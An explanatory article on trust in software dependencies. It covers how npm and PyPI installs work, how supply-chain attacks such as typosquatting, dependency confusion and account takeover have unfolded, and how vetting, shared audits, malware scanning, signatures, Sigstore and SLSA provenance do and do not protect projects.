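# Trust in software dependencies: vetting, signatures and reputation, and what happens when AI tools choose the packages

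## What does a software project trust when it installs a package?

Software teams take much of their code from packages, which are bundles of reusable code published under a name and a version number. A package might format dates, answer web requests or draw charts. A registry is the public service that stores packages and serves them by name. JavaScript has npm, Python has PyPI, and most other languages have their own. npm held over 3.5 million packages in July 2025, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025).

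Nearly anyone can publish a package. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) reports that, at the time, a developer could publish on npm by opening an account and running one command in a folder. It found no systematic review of the code and no rule that a package had to match any public source code. So a team that installs a package is running a stranger's program and trusting only its name, and a whole project may contain several hundred such programs.

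### One install command, step by step

Suppose a developer types `npm install express`. The `npm` program then fetches Express, a popular framework for answering web requests, from the npm registry.

The program first adds a line to the project's manifest, a file called `package.json` that lists the packages the project depends on directly. The line gives the package's name and, usually, a range of accepted versions. Version numbers have three parts, and by convention a maintainer raises the first for changes that break existing users' code, the middle one for new features and the last for bug fixes. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) gives an example of each common form. `^8.3.5` accepts 8.3.5 and later versions below 9.0.0. `~1.21.0` accepts 1.21.0 and later versions below 1.22.0. A bare `7.5.4` accepts only that version, which developers call pinning.

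npm writes the caret form by default. Its attraction is that security fixes arrive without anyone having to ask for them. The cost is that the developer has agreed in advance to run code that nobody has written yet. The maintainers of Express made the same choice for everyone downstream of them in March 2025, when Express (2025) moved its remaining dependencies from fixed versions to caret ranges.

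Next npm chooses a version of each package, normally the newest one in the range. It reads that package's own manifest for more names and ranges, and repeats until nothing is missing. Packages that are installed only because another package needs them are called transitive dependencies. New versions come out all the time, so the same manifest can produce a different set of packages from one day to the next.

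npm downloads the chosen packages and writes a lockfile, `package-lock.json`, which holds the exact version and hash of each one. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents; alter the file and the fingerprint no longer matches.) The purpose, in the words of npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, is that colleagues and build servers "install exactly the same dependencies". That is a guarantee of sameness only. If the first install fetched a malicious version, the lockfile will reproduce it on every other machine. It also has a narrower reach than many people assume. As He and colleagues point out, a package author cannot pass a lockfile on to the people who install the package, and each time a team regenerates its own lockfile the ranges apply again.

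Finally, the project trusts install scripts, which are code in a package that runs automatically at installation. Legitimate packages use them for tasks such as compiling a component for the user's machine. For most of its history, npm ran these scripts for every package in the tree, and Zimmermann and colleagues note that they ran with the user's own permissions on the operating system. A script could therefore read whatever the developer could read, including saved passwords and the keys to company servers. Attackers like install scripts because they are fast. GitHub, which runs npm, explained in 2026 that a script can steal credentials at once instead of waiting for somebody to start the application. The Hacker News' *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default* (2026) quotes GitHub calling them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem".

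That default has now changed. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm 12, released in July, blocks dependencies' install scripts unless the project has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that developers use a command to review the scripts awaiting approval and save the approved list in the manifest. Stéphane Robert found from the registry's timestamps that pnpm, a rival program, had turned scripts off eighteen months earlier.

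Blocking the script does not make the package safe, though, because the application still loads the package's ordinary code when it starts. Zimmermann and colleagues stress that JavaScript does not isolate packages from one another. Each package runs with the full privileges of the whole application. On a server, a package meant only to pad text can also open files and send them over the network.

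### How three packages become dozens

Take a small project that asks for three packages: React, which builds web interfaces; Vite, a tool for assembling a site's files; and Express. A web-monitoring service has counted what current versions of each put on disk, in *How many dependencies an npm package and project has*, and DepScope, a package-information service, lists the 28 packages that Express asks for by name. Together they give this tree:

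```
project (its manifest names 3 packages)
├── react 19.2      brings nothing else
├── vite 8.2        brings 15 more
└── express 5.2     brings 67 more
    ├── body-parser
    ├── debug
    ├── cookie
    ├── 25 others that Express names itself
    └── 39 that those 28 packages need in turn
```

The developer chose three packages and installed up to 85, with the exact number depending on whether any overlap. Nobody on the team chose `debug`, and few would notice it was there.

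Real projects are larger. In the same measurements, a new website built with the Next.js framework has 10 or 11 packages in its manifest and 348 installed. A different set of starting options gave 423. About 87% of that dependency tree is development tooling that never reaches the finished site, but this tooling runs on developers' machines, where the credentials are. He et al. found a similar pattern in popular, active GitHub projects from 2022 and 2023. The median project had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies, or 23 and 848 with development tools included.

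Reported counts for commercial software are higher still. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 audited codebases and reports a mean of 1,180 open-source components per application, up from 911 a year before. In a typical codebase, 64% of components are transitive. Black Duck, which sells scanning tools, also counts copied code fragments that no manifest lists, so its total is not comparable with a count of installed packages.

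The number of packages a project depends on varies by language and by how they are counted. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 50 popular projects in each of ten ecosystems and found a mean of 83.7 packages for npm, 80.3 for Java's Maven and only 10.2 for PyPI. The Java projects declared an average of 5.4 packages directly, compared with 30.9 for npm; in one example, eight declared packages became 127. *PyPitfall* (2025) reports an average of 129.6 transitive dependencies per PyPI package, but it covers 378,573 packages instead of 50 and counts a package each time it appears in the tree, so its figure is not a count of distinct packages.

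*Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.3% of about 1.08 million npm packages rely on at least one other, so well over a third rely on none. The number of packages a project needs can also fall. Express needed 86 in September 2024 and needs 68 now.

Installing a package also means trusting the people who publish it and its dependencies. The standard figures come from Zimmermann and colleagues, who used data up to April 2018 to calculate that installing an average npm package meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the account holders with the right to publish new versions. Between 2011 and 2018, the number of direct dependencies per package rose only from 1.3 to 2.8, while the number of transitive dependencies rose to about 80. The monitoring service found no newer count of maintainers.

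Depending on strangers can cause harm even without malice. In March 2016 the programmer Azer Koçulu deleted his packages from npm because he was angry at losing another package name to a company. One of the deleted packages was `left-pad`, eleven lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects that relied on it, many indirectly, could not be built until npm restored it about two hours later.

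### The arithmetic of many small risks

Suppose that each package in a tree has a probability $p$ of being compromised in a given year. One package stays clean with probability $1-p$. If the packages' fates are independent of one another, all $n$ of them stay clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance that at least one does not is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 300 packages has a yearly risk of 0.1%, the combined yearly risk is $1-0.999^{300}$, or about 26%. At the same risk per package, it is 8% for the 85-package tree above and 69% for an application with 1,180 packages.

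These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumed 0.1% risk per package. At 0.01%, the 300-package project faces a 3% risk instead of 26%. The formula also gives the chance that at least one package in the tree is compromised, but the project may not install the bad version. A team that uses a lockfile and doesn't update its dependencies that week may avoid the attack entirely.

The formula also assumes that packages are compromised independently of each other, which is doubtful. Zimmermann and colleagues counted 391 maintainers whose packages each reached more than 10,000 others, so one stolen password can compromise many packages at once. In 2025, according to Black Duck, the Shai-Hulud worm automatically stole publishing credentials from the machines it infected and used them to release poisoned versions of the victims' other packages. If one maintainer owned all 300 packages,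 and theft of that account were the only danger, the yearly chance of a compromise would be 0.1%, but all 300 packages would be compromised on the same day. So for a given average risk per package, the formula overstates how often a project will face a compromise and understates how many packages will be affected at once.

### Three questions about a package

Trusting a package involves at least three separate beliefs, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

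1. *Is this the package that was meant?* The name in the command may be misspelt, misremembered or simply wrong.
2. *Did it come from the source it names?* A package's page names a maintainer and usually a public code repository. The file that npm delivers may have come from neither.
3. *Is the code safe?* The right package from the right source can still contain a serious flaw, or malware.

Vetting means having people or tools examine a package, before or after adopting it, and is meant to establish whether the code is safe. A signature is meant to show where the package came from. A provenance attestation, for example, is a signed record of the repository and build process that produced the package. Malware can carry a valid signature, because the signature covers where the code came from, not what it does. Reputation is harder to classify, because teams treat a high download count as a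 sign that they have found the package they meant and a maintainer's good record as a sign that the code is safe. They do both without reading the code.

### The main ways in

In *typosquatting*, an attacker registers a name close to that of a real package and waits for somebody to mistype the real name in an install command or a manifest. The attacker doesn't have to forge anything or break into an account, because the victim has asked for the wrong package by name. Attackers can also register package names that AI models invent.

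*Dependency confusion* can make an installer fetch an attacker's public package instead of a company's internal one, even when the name is typed correctly. The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated it in 2021, and his article *Dependency Confusion* describes his fascination with "the level of trust we put in a simple command". Companies keep internal packages in private registries, under names they never register publicly, and Birsan published packages with those names on the public registries. As Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* describes, the public copy carries a higher version number, so an installer that checks both registries chooses it. Willison (2021), in a note on the article also titled *Dependency Confusion*, pointed out that the `--extra-index-url` option of Python's installer behaves this way. Debian's copy of the npm manual treats a name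 and version together as an identifier "assumed to be completely unique", an assumption that fails when an installer uses two registries. Birsan's harmless test packages ran inside more than 35 technology companies, including Microsoft, Tesla and Uber, as Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* reported, and earned him over $130,000 in bounties.

A *hostile maintainer* has the right to publish a package and abuses it. Sometimes the attacker gets that right by asking for it. In the 2018 event-stream case, which Zimmermann and colleagues describe, an attacker persuaded the maintainer to share publishing rights, then removed the maintainer and became the sole owner. Users received the package they intended to install, from its registered owner, so only an examination of the code could have caught the problem. Event-stream was not an unusually valuable target, since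 1,165 other packages reached at least as many dependents.

*Account takeover* means stealing a real maintainer's credentials to publish malware under that person's name. One such attack, which exploited most of the install process, targeted axios, a package for making web requests on which 174,000 other npm packages depend. The attacker got into the maintainer's computer through an impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting, according to the maintainer's post-mortem, quoted in a mailing-list message by Solar Designer (2026). On 31 March 2026 the attacker released axios versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* compared 1.14.1 with the version before it and found all 85 source files identical. Only the manifest had changed, with a new line that listed `plain-crypto-js` as a dependency.

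Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) reports that the compromised axios releases brought in a package named to resemble the genuine `crypto-js`. As soon as npm installed that package, it downloaded and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. npm removed the releases after about three hours. During that time, a project that accepted axios `^1.14.0` and had no lockfile would have installed the bad version as a routine bug fix. Even a careful review of axios's own source code would have found nothing wrong.

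In a *hijacked build*, an attacker exploits the process that turns source code into a package. Many projects publish through an automated workflow that fetches the source, assembles the package and uploads it to the registry. An attacker who controls that workflow, or steals the secrets stored in it, can publish malware while the public source code stays clean. Robert attributes the compromise of dozens of packages from the AntV project to secrets that the Shai-Hulud worm stole from GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running such workflows. Checks of origin can miss this kind of attack because the package may really have come from the build process it names.

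Attackers created 66% of the malicious packages that Black Duck identified in 2025 and hijacked the other 34% from legitimate projects. These percentages don't measure how many users were affected. A new impostor package has no users until someone installs it by mistake, but a hijacked package is already listed in other projects' manifests, often with a caret before the version number that allows newer compatible releases to be installed.

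## How do teams vet dependencies, and how much gets checked?

A package that was harmless when a team adopted it can become malicious in its next release, so teams have to keep vetting it for as long as they use it. Russ Cox, who had worked for a decade on Google's internal source code system and built the Go language's support for dependencies, gives the standard advice at length in *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019). He compares adopting a package to hiring a developer you don't know, whose references you would check first.

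Before a team adopts a package, Cox recommends reading some of its code, running its tests, and checking its bug reports and change history for signs that somebody still fixes things. The team should also look it up in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known flaws, and ideally repeat all these checks for every transitive dependency. How much to check depends on how much harm a failure would do, so a hobby project can skip most of this.

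Cox's own example is PCRE, a popular package for matching text patterns. In 2006, he and Jeff Dean planned to use it in a search engine for source code. Google's security team told them that PCRE had a history of buffer overflows, a type of memory error that attackers can exploit. In one basic test, a search tool built on PCRE ran 70 times slower than the fastest alternative. Cox and Dean considered running part of PCRE in a sandbox, then replaced it piece by piece until none of it was left.

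Each update needs to be checked again. Cox would at least skim the diff (the lines that changed between two versions), rerun the tests and look for new packages that the update brings in. The event-stream attacker hid malicious code in a newly added package, and the axios attacker did the same eight years later.

While a team reads the code of a new version, though, it keeps running the old one. On 7 March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a Java package for building websites, disclosed a serious flaw and released a fix. The credit agency Equifax scanned its systems twice in the next eight days but missed a group of public-facing servers. Investigators later found that someone had exploited the flaw at Equifax as early as 10 March. In May, attackers found the servers and stole the details of 148 million people. Cox concludes that for a team with good tests, delaying an upgrade is usually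 riskier than upgrading quickly. That holds for known flaws, but a hijacked release does the most harm to the teams that upgrade fastest.

### How much of the code anyone reads

Cox doubts that any developer does all this for every new dependency, and admits to having done only some of it for some packages. In the later essay *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Cox writes more bluntly that, when code comes from strangers, "almost no one is checking the code" (quoted in Slashdot's *Secure Software Supply Chains, Urges Former Go Lead Russ Cox*, 2025).

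*Trusting code in the wild* (Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 285 developers who use Rust, a language with an unusually active security community. Only 24% said they often review dependencies before adding or updating them, and some called it infeasible to review every change. 51% said they often consider who wrote the code. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 134 developers and 17 security experts, who rated code review as the best safeguard available and one of the most expensive.

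Code may instead be reviewed upstream, by maintainers checking one another's work. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) measured this for the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four registries, using up to ten recent updates per package. Their tool traced every changed line to the commit (the recorded change in the public repository) that introduced it. A line counted as reviewed if someone other than its author had approved, merged or committed the change. This test is generous, since people can merge code without reading it closely.

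The tool could analyse 24,944 updates, about three quarters of those selected, and nearly all of these had changes it could trace:

| Registry | Share of changed lines reviewed (median update) | Updates fully reviewed | Updates with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 42.9% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
| npm | 5.9% | 1.2% | 48.9% |
| PyPI | 52.7% | 24.3% | 30.0% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 31.0% | 5.1% | 31.3% |
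| All four | 27.2% | 11.0% | 36.5% |

The npm figure is probably too low because many npm packages contain JavaScript that was generated from other source files, and the tool could not trace those lines. But the median was still only 6.1% among npm updates with no untraceable content. Imtiaz and Williams suggest that scores are low because maintainers review contributions from outsiders but not their own. The data end in 2021. They count review by a package's own maintainers, so they don't show how often teams read the packages they install.

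In the same measurements, 20.1% of updates, and 34.7% of those on npm, had at least one file in the package that was missing from the public repository. Most of these mismatches had innocent explanations, such as generated code or a file the maintainer had included by accident. Even so, a reviewer who reads the repository can't be sure of having read everything the team will install without rebuilding the package from source and comparing the two.

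### The hours in a mid-sized tree

*Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* describes a program with 20 direct and 161 indirect dependencies, or 181 packages. Suppose each package releases six updates a year and each update changes 51 lines, the median across the four registries. A reviewer reads 200 lines an hour and spends another ten minutes per update fetching the two versions and working out what the change is for. The yearly bill is then:

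- 181 × 6 = 1,086 updates
- 1,086 × 51 ÷ 200 ≈ 277 hours of reading
- 1,086 × 10 minutes = 181 hours of preparation

That makes 458 hours, or more than eleven weeks of full-time work, not counting the first read of each package. The release rate and reading speed are assumptions, and the median does not reflect a few very large updates. If the average update were five times the median, the total would be about 1,570 hours, close to a working year for one person.

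Few companies would pay for all those hours of review on their own, because reviewers would find nothing in most of them. At the 0.1% yearly risk per package assumed earlier, a team with 181 dependencies has about a one in six chance of facing a compromised package in a given year, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the malicious lines.

### Sharing audits with cargo-vet

Thousands of teams install the same updates, so one careful audit could serve them all. cargo-vet, a tool Mozilla built for Rust, records audits and lets other organisations reuse them. It checks each package in a project against a list of audits and fails if no one the project trusts has audited that version.

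Suppose a team has audited version 1.4.0 of a package and wants to move to 1.4.2. A developer asks cargo-vet for the diff, reads it and certifies it. The tool then writes an entry like this one in a file in the team's repository:

```
[[audits.example-package]]
who = "A. Reviewer"
criteria = "safe-to-deploy"
delta = "1.4.0 -> 1.4.2"
```

The entry covers only the change between the two versions. cargo-vet accepts 1.4.2 because one audit covers 1.4.0 and another covers the change from 1.4.0 to 1.4.2. The "safe-to-deploy" criterion is a stronger claim than "safe-to-run", which suits tools that developers use on their own machines and never ship.

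A second company can add the first company's audit file to its own configuration, and cargo-vet then counts those audits as if the second company's staff had made them. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025), a tool for scoring trust in Rust packages, collects audits from organisations including Google, Mozilla and the Bytecode Alliance, an industry group. If ten companies had the same 181 dependencies and divided the work evenly, each would spend about 46 hours a year instead of 458.

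The importing company has to trust the auditors' skill and honesty. When a team first sets up cargo-vet, the tool exempts the packages already in the project so that work can continue, and nothing forces the team to audit them later. The method would be harder to apply to npm, where much of the published code is machine-generated and hard to read.

### Scores, flaw databases and inventories

Most teams use quicker checks instead of reading a dependency's code. OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, runs automated checks on a project's practices, scores each from 0 to 10 and combines the scores into a weighted average. The checks include whether the project is active, whether it protects its main branch from unreviewed changes, and whether it has known flaws that nobody has fixed. According to Imtiaz and Williams, the code-review check looked at the last 30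 commits for evidence that a second person had reviewed them.

Scorecard evaluates a project's repository and does not inspect the file that the registry delivers. An attacker who publishes malware with a stolen npm password can therefore leave the repository and its score unchanged. A good score also reflects past conduct, which may not predict what happens after a maintainer hands the project to a stranger. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) compares security practices in npm with the number of vulnerabilities in a project's dependencies and the speed of updates and fixes, but these measures provide little evidence about deliberate attacks.

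Researchers also disagree on what a single score should contain. *DCI* (2026) proposes an index of nine factors, including reputation, documentation and release habits, weighted using a survey of just ten developers. In its pilot on popular Python packages, the security measures barely distinguished between packages. Many developers settle for simpler signals such as stars and download counts.

Vulnerability scanners check only whether a project contains a package version with a known flaw. A scanner reads the lockfile and compares each package's name and version with public lists, such as the CVE catalogue and OSV, a database that combines several sources of advisories. When it finds a match, it reports the flaw and usually the first version that fixes it. A scan takes seconds, so a team can run one on every build. But scanners produce many false alarms, because a project may never call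 the faulty code.

The larger limitation is that a version-matching scanner can only flag a problem that someone has already discovered and listed. Phoenix Security's *Miasma Is Back* (2026) describes a worm that compromised 57 npm packages, with about 647,000 combined monthly downloads, in June 2026. None of the main databases listed the malicious versions while they were available, so a scanner of this kind would have missed them.

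A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a finished product. It helps with Equifax's problem of finding which running servers contain Struts, which a lockfile does not record. In 2019, Cox's team was experimenting with writing the list of package versions into every finished Go program, so that a scan of the servers could find it. With accurate SBOMs, a company could have found every product containing axios 1.14.1 within minutes of the warning. Before the warning, the SBOMs would have listed it like any other package.

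### Scanning for malware

Malware scanners examine the package itself, so they can catch attacks that no database lists yet. *Mut-8694* (2024), Datadog's report on a campaign against npm and PyPI, mentions one scanner, GuardDog, which applies rules to a package's code and metadata. A typical rule might flag an install script that downloads and runs a program. Security companies continuously scan new releases and have analysts review the alerts. In *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*, Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido recounts finding one Shai-Hulud wave this way, in a queue of alerts from the previous hour.

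Fixed rules miss well-disguised malicious code, and language models can help by working out what the code does. Zahan, Burckhardt and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* on 5,115 packages, 2,180 of them malicious. Of the packages GPT-4 flagged, 99% were malicious, and it missed about 5% of the malicious ones. A conventional scanner with custom rules was clearly less precise. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4.

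False alarms matter more on a real registry, where nearly all new releases are harmless. The GPT-4 results imply that it wrongly flagged somewhat under 1% of the harmless packages. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* quotes an April 2026 post in which GitHub said it already scanned every version on npm and found malicious code in hundreds of new packages a day. GitHub said a person confirmed each detection before npm acted, because even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

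Until July, that check came after publication, when people could already install the package. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would now scan each new release before making it available. The scan typically takes about five minutes, after which npm publishes the release, blocks it or holds it for manual review. Maintainers of legitimate software that resembles malware, such as tools for testing a company's defences, must declare it and include a file explaining its purpose.

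OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, welcomed the change but doubted that human review could fit into five minutes, so it inferred that blocking must now be automatic. That may be right for clear cases, though the option to hold a package would give people time to review it. GitHub has published no catch rate, so outsiders have to judge the scanner by the malicious packages it misses.

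### Two failures in 2026

The first public test came within six weeks, on 7 September, when four npm packages carried a copy of the Shai-Hulud worm. The worm's main file had the same hash as one from a wave of attacks on 19 May. Security firms had published that hash and analysed the file months earlier. In *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, Woollacott (2026) reports Eriksen's complaint that a registry which scans every release should not miss such a familiar file.

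Corgea (2026), a security company, reconstructed the timing from npm's records. The four releases went up at 09:25 UTC, and npm replaced them with empty placeholders at 13:50, nearly four and a half hours later. GitHub published its advisories a minute after that, so a scanner that relied on them would have found nothing until the packages were gone. OpenSourceMalware had predicted that npm's new check would miss sophisticated attacks but catch anything that reused a Shai-Hulud pattern word for word. Even that prediction was too optimistic, because the check missed this file. GitHub had promised only to block "the malware we can detect", and the reports do not explain why the scanner failed to detect it.

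The second failure lasted much longer. In October 2026 the security firms CloudSEK and Checkmarx exposed a campaign they named MALFEX, apparently the work of one person who had published packages on npm since August 2023. According to The Hacker News' *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (2026), eight of the twelve packages were malicious, and one of them, `function-flag`, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. Three, including `function-flag`, were still available on 7 October, after the firms had published their findings.

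`function-flag` draws pictures out of text characters. In its latest version, an install script runs what looks like a demonstration and selects a typeface called Bloody. This triggers hidden code that downloads a Windows program and runs it without showing a window. A second package, `function-color`, contains no malware but lists `function-flag` as a dependency, so a scan of `function-color` alone would find nothing. GitHub's earlier scanning of every version covered `function-flag`. The package never went through npm's later check of new releases at the point of publication, because the maintainer last updated it in August 2025, almost a year before that check began.

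eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that advisories did not cover some of the threats either. Later in October, The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) described another package linked to the campaign. It kept its loader in a compiled Windows file, where a reviewer reading the JavaScript would not find it.

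The 40,767 downloads overstate the number of victims, because the malware ran only on Windows. Mirrors, automated builds and security scanners also download packages, and `function-flag` averaged only about 45 downloads a day. The case shows how long malware can stay on a public registry, but not how much damage it did.

### How quickly other attacks are caught

Defenders of scanning can point out that people catch many attacks within hours, but some malicious packages stay up for months. In September 2025 an attacker hijacked 18 popular npm packages, and the bad versions were available for about two and a half hours, according to BeyondMachines' *Major NPM supply chain attack compromises 18 popular packages, injects cryptocurrency-stealing malware* (2025). OpenSourceMalware gives a typical range of six minutes to six weeks. IT Pro's *Hackers are using these malicious npm packages to target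 developers* describes ten packages that stayed up for about four months and were downloaded nearly 10,000 times.

| Attack | Time available to install |
|---|---|
| 18 popular packages, September 2025 | about 2.5 hours |
| axios, March 2026 | about 3 hours |
| Reused Shai-Hulud file, September 2026 | about 4.5 hours |
| Ten credential-stealing packages | about 4 months |
| `function-flag` | over 2 years |

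In these cases, the malicious releases caught fastest were in widely used packages, where thousands of people and several security companies notice a strange release. Obscure packages get less attention, but they also have fewer users to harm. The argument that malicious releases are caught quickly is therefore fair for the attacks that threaten most teams, but it is incomplete because detection times are known only for attacks that were found. Even a few hours' exposure is a risk, so some teams wait a few days before accepting any new release, a rule known as a cooldown.

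### What European law will require

Vetting has so far been mostly voluntary. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which took effect in December 2024, makes some of it a legal duty for manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. They must exercise due diligence over third-party components, including free open-source packages, so that they do not weaken the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell the component's maintainer and fix the flaw in its own product. Volunteers who publish packages without a commercial purpose do not have a manufacturer's duties.

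Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties, including due diligence on components, apply from 11 December 2027. Breaking the main security requirements can then bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble gives examples of due diligence, such as checking that a component receives regular security updates, searching public databases for known flaws and running extra security tests. None of these requires anyone to read the component's code. Manufacturers must also draw up an SBOM, but it only has to cover top-level dependencies. For the median GitHub project that He and colleagues measured, the shortest compliant SBOM would list 11 packages and omit the other 150.

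## What does a signature on a package prove?

Reading a package's code takes hours, but a computer can check in a fraction of a second whether the package has changed and where it came from. A team can therefore run these checks on every package in its dependency tree, including those nobody on the team chose. The hard part is knowing what a successful check proves.

### Hashes and keys

The simplest check uses the hashes in the lockfile. When npm installs a package from a lockfile, it computes the hash of the downloaded file and stops if the result differs from the recorded one. No known method can produce a different file with the same hash, so a match proves that the file is the one the team locked. This protects the team if somebody later swaps the file on the registry or on a company's mirror, but it doesn't show that the first download was genuine.

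*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes how the Go language's tools check each download against a public log of the expected hash for every published version. This lets even a first-time user confirm that the file is the same one everybody else received. But the log also includes the hashes of packages published by attackers, so those packages pass the check too.

A signer uses a private key to turn a file's hash into a digital signature, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. It doesn't show who that was, so a signature made with a stolen key is also valid.

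npm signs every package with a key of its own. When npm introduced an earlier form of these signatures, it explained that they showed only that no middleman had altered a package on its way from the registry, and added: "You still have to trust us." An attacker who uploads malware with a stolen password also gets npm's signature on it.

### Why PGP signatures disappointed

For many years PyPI let maintainers upload their own signatures made with PGP, an encryption system from the early 1990s in which each person creates a long-lived key, protects it and publishes the public half. PyPI began to ignore these signatures in May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) attributes the decision to the results of an audit. Over three years, maintainers had uploaded about 50,000 signatures made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the main public key servers, and nearly half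 of the rest had expired or lacked a proper link to an identity. Users could meaningfully verify signatures from only 36% of the keys. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, those signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time.

Some users thought this unfair. One reply in the discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* pointed out that PyPI's administrators had talked for years about dropping the feature, which discouraged people from adopting it. That may well explain why so few packages had signatures, but it explains the state of the keys less well, since the people who did sign were presumably the keenest.

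The underlying problem was that nothing connected a key to a package. *PEP 740* (Woodruff, Tuesca and Ingram, 2024), the standard that replaced PGP on PyPI, notes that the registry could not check a signature at upload because it had no way to find the right public key. Users had the same problem. PyPI's *Attestation internals* contrasts the statement "Alice signed for foo" with the same statement about "Key 0x1234...", and PGP users had to work with roughly the second kind.

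PGP works much better where there is only one key to distribute. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, signs a list of its packages' hashes with a central archive key, and the user's computer already has the public half. PyPI would have needed to give users the public keys of thousands of developers they don't know.

### Signing without a long-lived key

Sigstore, a free public signing service, avoids the problem by giving each signature a key that lasts only minutes. Suppose that a project called `example-package` publishes from a release workflow on GitHub Actions. Signing then goes as follows:

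1. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short statement, signed by GitHub, that the request comes from `release.yml` in the repository `example-org/example-package`.
2. The workflow creates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to that repository and workflow. The certificate expires within minutes.
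3. The workflow signs a statement that contains the package's filename and hash, and then discards the private key.
4. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the time.

The log exists because people will check the signature months or years after the certificate has expired. Its timestamp shows that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid. Maintainers can also check the log for signatures that somebody else made in their project's name.

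An attacker has no permanent signing key to steal, and the identity is human-readable. LWN's comparison with PGP lists dependence on a few central organisations as a drawback. A user has to trust GitHub to issue honest tokens and Sigstore to issue honest certificates. The maintainer also has to keep the repository secure. PyPI's *Security model* warns that any workflow in it can request a token if it has the right permission.

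### Trusted publishing and attestations

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token to log in to the registry. The maintainer tells PyPI or npm once which repository and workflow may publish the package. At each release, the workflow presents its token, and the registry checks it against the registration and grants permission to upload for a short time. The build server therefore no longer needs a stored password. PyPI advises maintainers to guard a trusted publisher as carefully as a password, because anyone who can run the workflow can publish. A registration that relies on a repository's name can also fail to protect the package if someone else takes over that name.

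All this is enough for the registry, but users need a record they can check themselves, and the attestation provides it. npm introduced its version in April 2023, and GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) describes the aim as "a direct line" from the package back to the exact source commit. When a maintainer adds `--provenance` to the publish command, a green check mark appears on the package's page. npm's *Viewing package provenance* lists the details behind it: the build environment, the workflow run, the source commit, the workflow file and the entry in the public log.

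npm provenance and trusted publishing are separate features, and a project can have one without the other. The sample workflow in GitHub's *npm provenance public beta* (2023) signs the provenance with an identity token but still logs in to npm with a stored one. Somebody who stole that stored token could publish from a laptop, without any provenance, and npm would accept the release.

PyPI followed with attestations in November 2024. According to PyPI (2024), a project gets them automatically if it publishes from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, using the official upload action. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build the feature, adds that version 1.11.0 of that action turned them on by default, so most such projects didn't need to change anything. PEP 740 requires the registry to verify every attestation and reject the upload if one fails,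 a check that was never possible with PGP.

PyPI accepts two kinds of statement. The default, a publish attestation, records only that a particular trusted publisher released the file. The other, SLSA provenance, also records where the source code came from. Willison shows the publish attestation for a test release of the Python tool `llm`. It lists the publisher, which is `publish.yml` in the repository `simonw/llm`, along with the filename and its hash.

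### How hard is provenance to forge?

A provenance record is only as reliable as the system that wrote it. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades that system. SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero:

| Level | Requirement | Aimed at | Effort needed to forge the provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists and shows how the package was built | Mistakes | Trivial |
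| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | A deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one |
| Build L3 | The platform is hardened: builds cannot influence one another, and build steps cannot reach the signing secrets | Tampering during the build | Exploiting a vulnerability, which is beyond most attackers |

At L1 the record may be incomplete or unsigned. It helps a team find out which commit a package came from and can reveal that a maintainer accidentally built from the wrong one, but anybody could write a false record.

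npm's built-in provenance reaches L2, according to SLSA. An outsider therefore can't produce a record that points to a repository the outsider doesn't control. However, L2 allows one build to affect the next and allows code running in the build to reach the identity used for signing, a gap that attackers exploited in the TanStack packages in May 2026.

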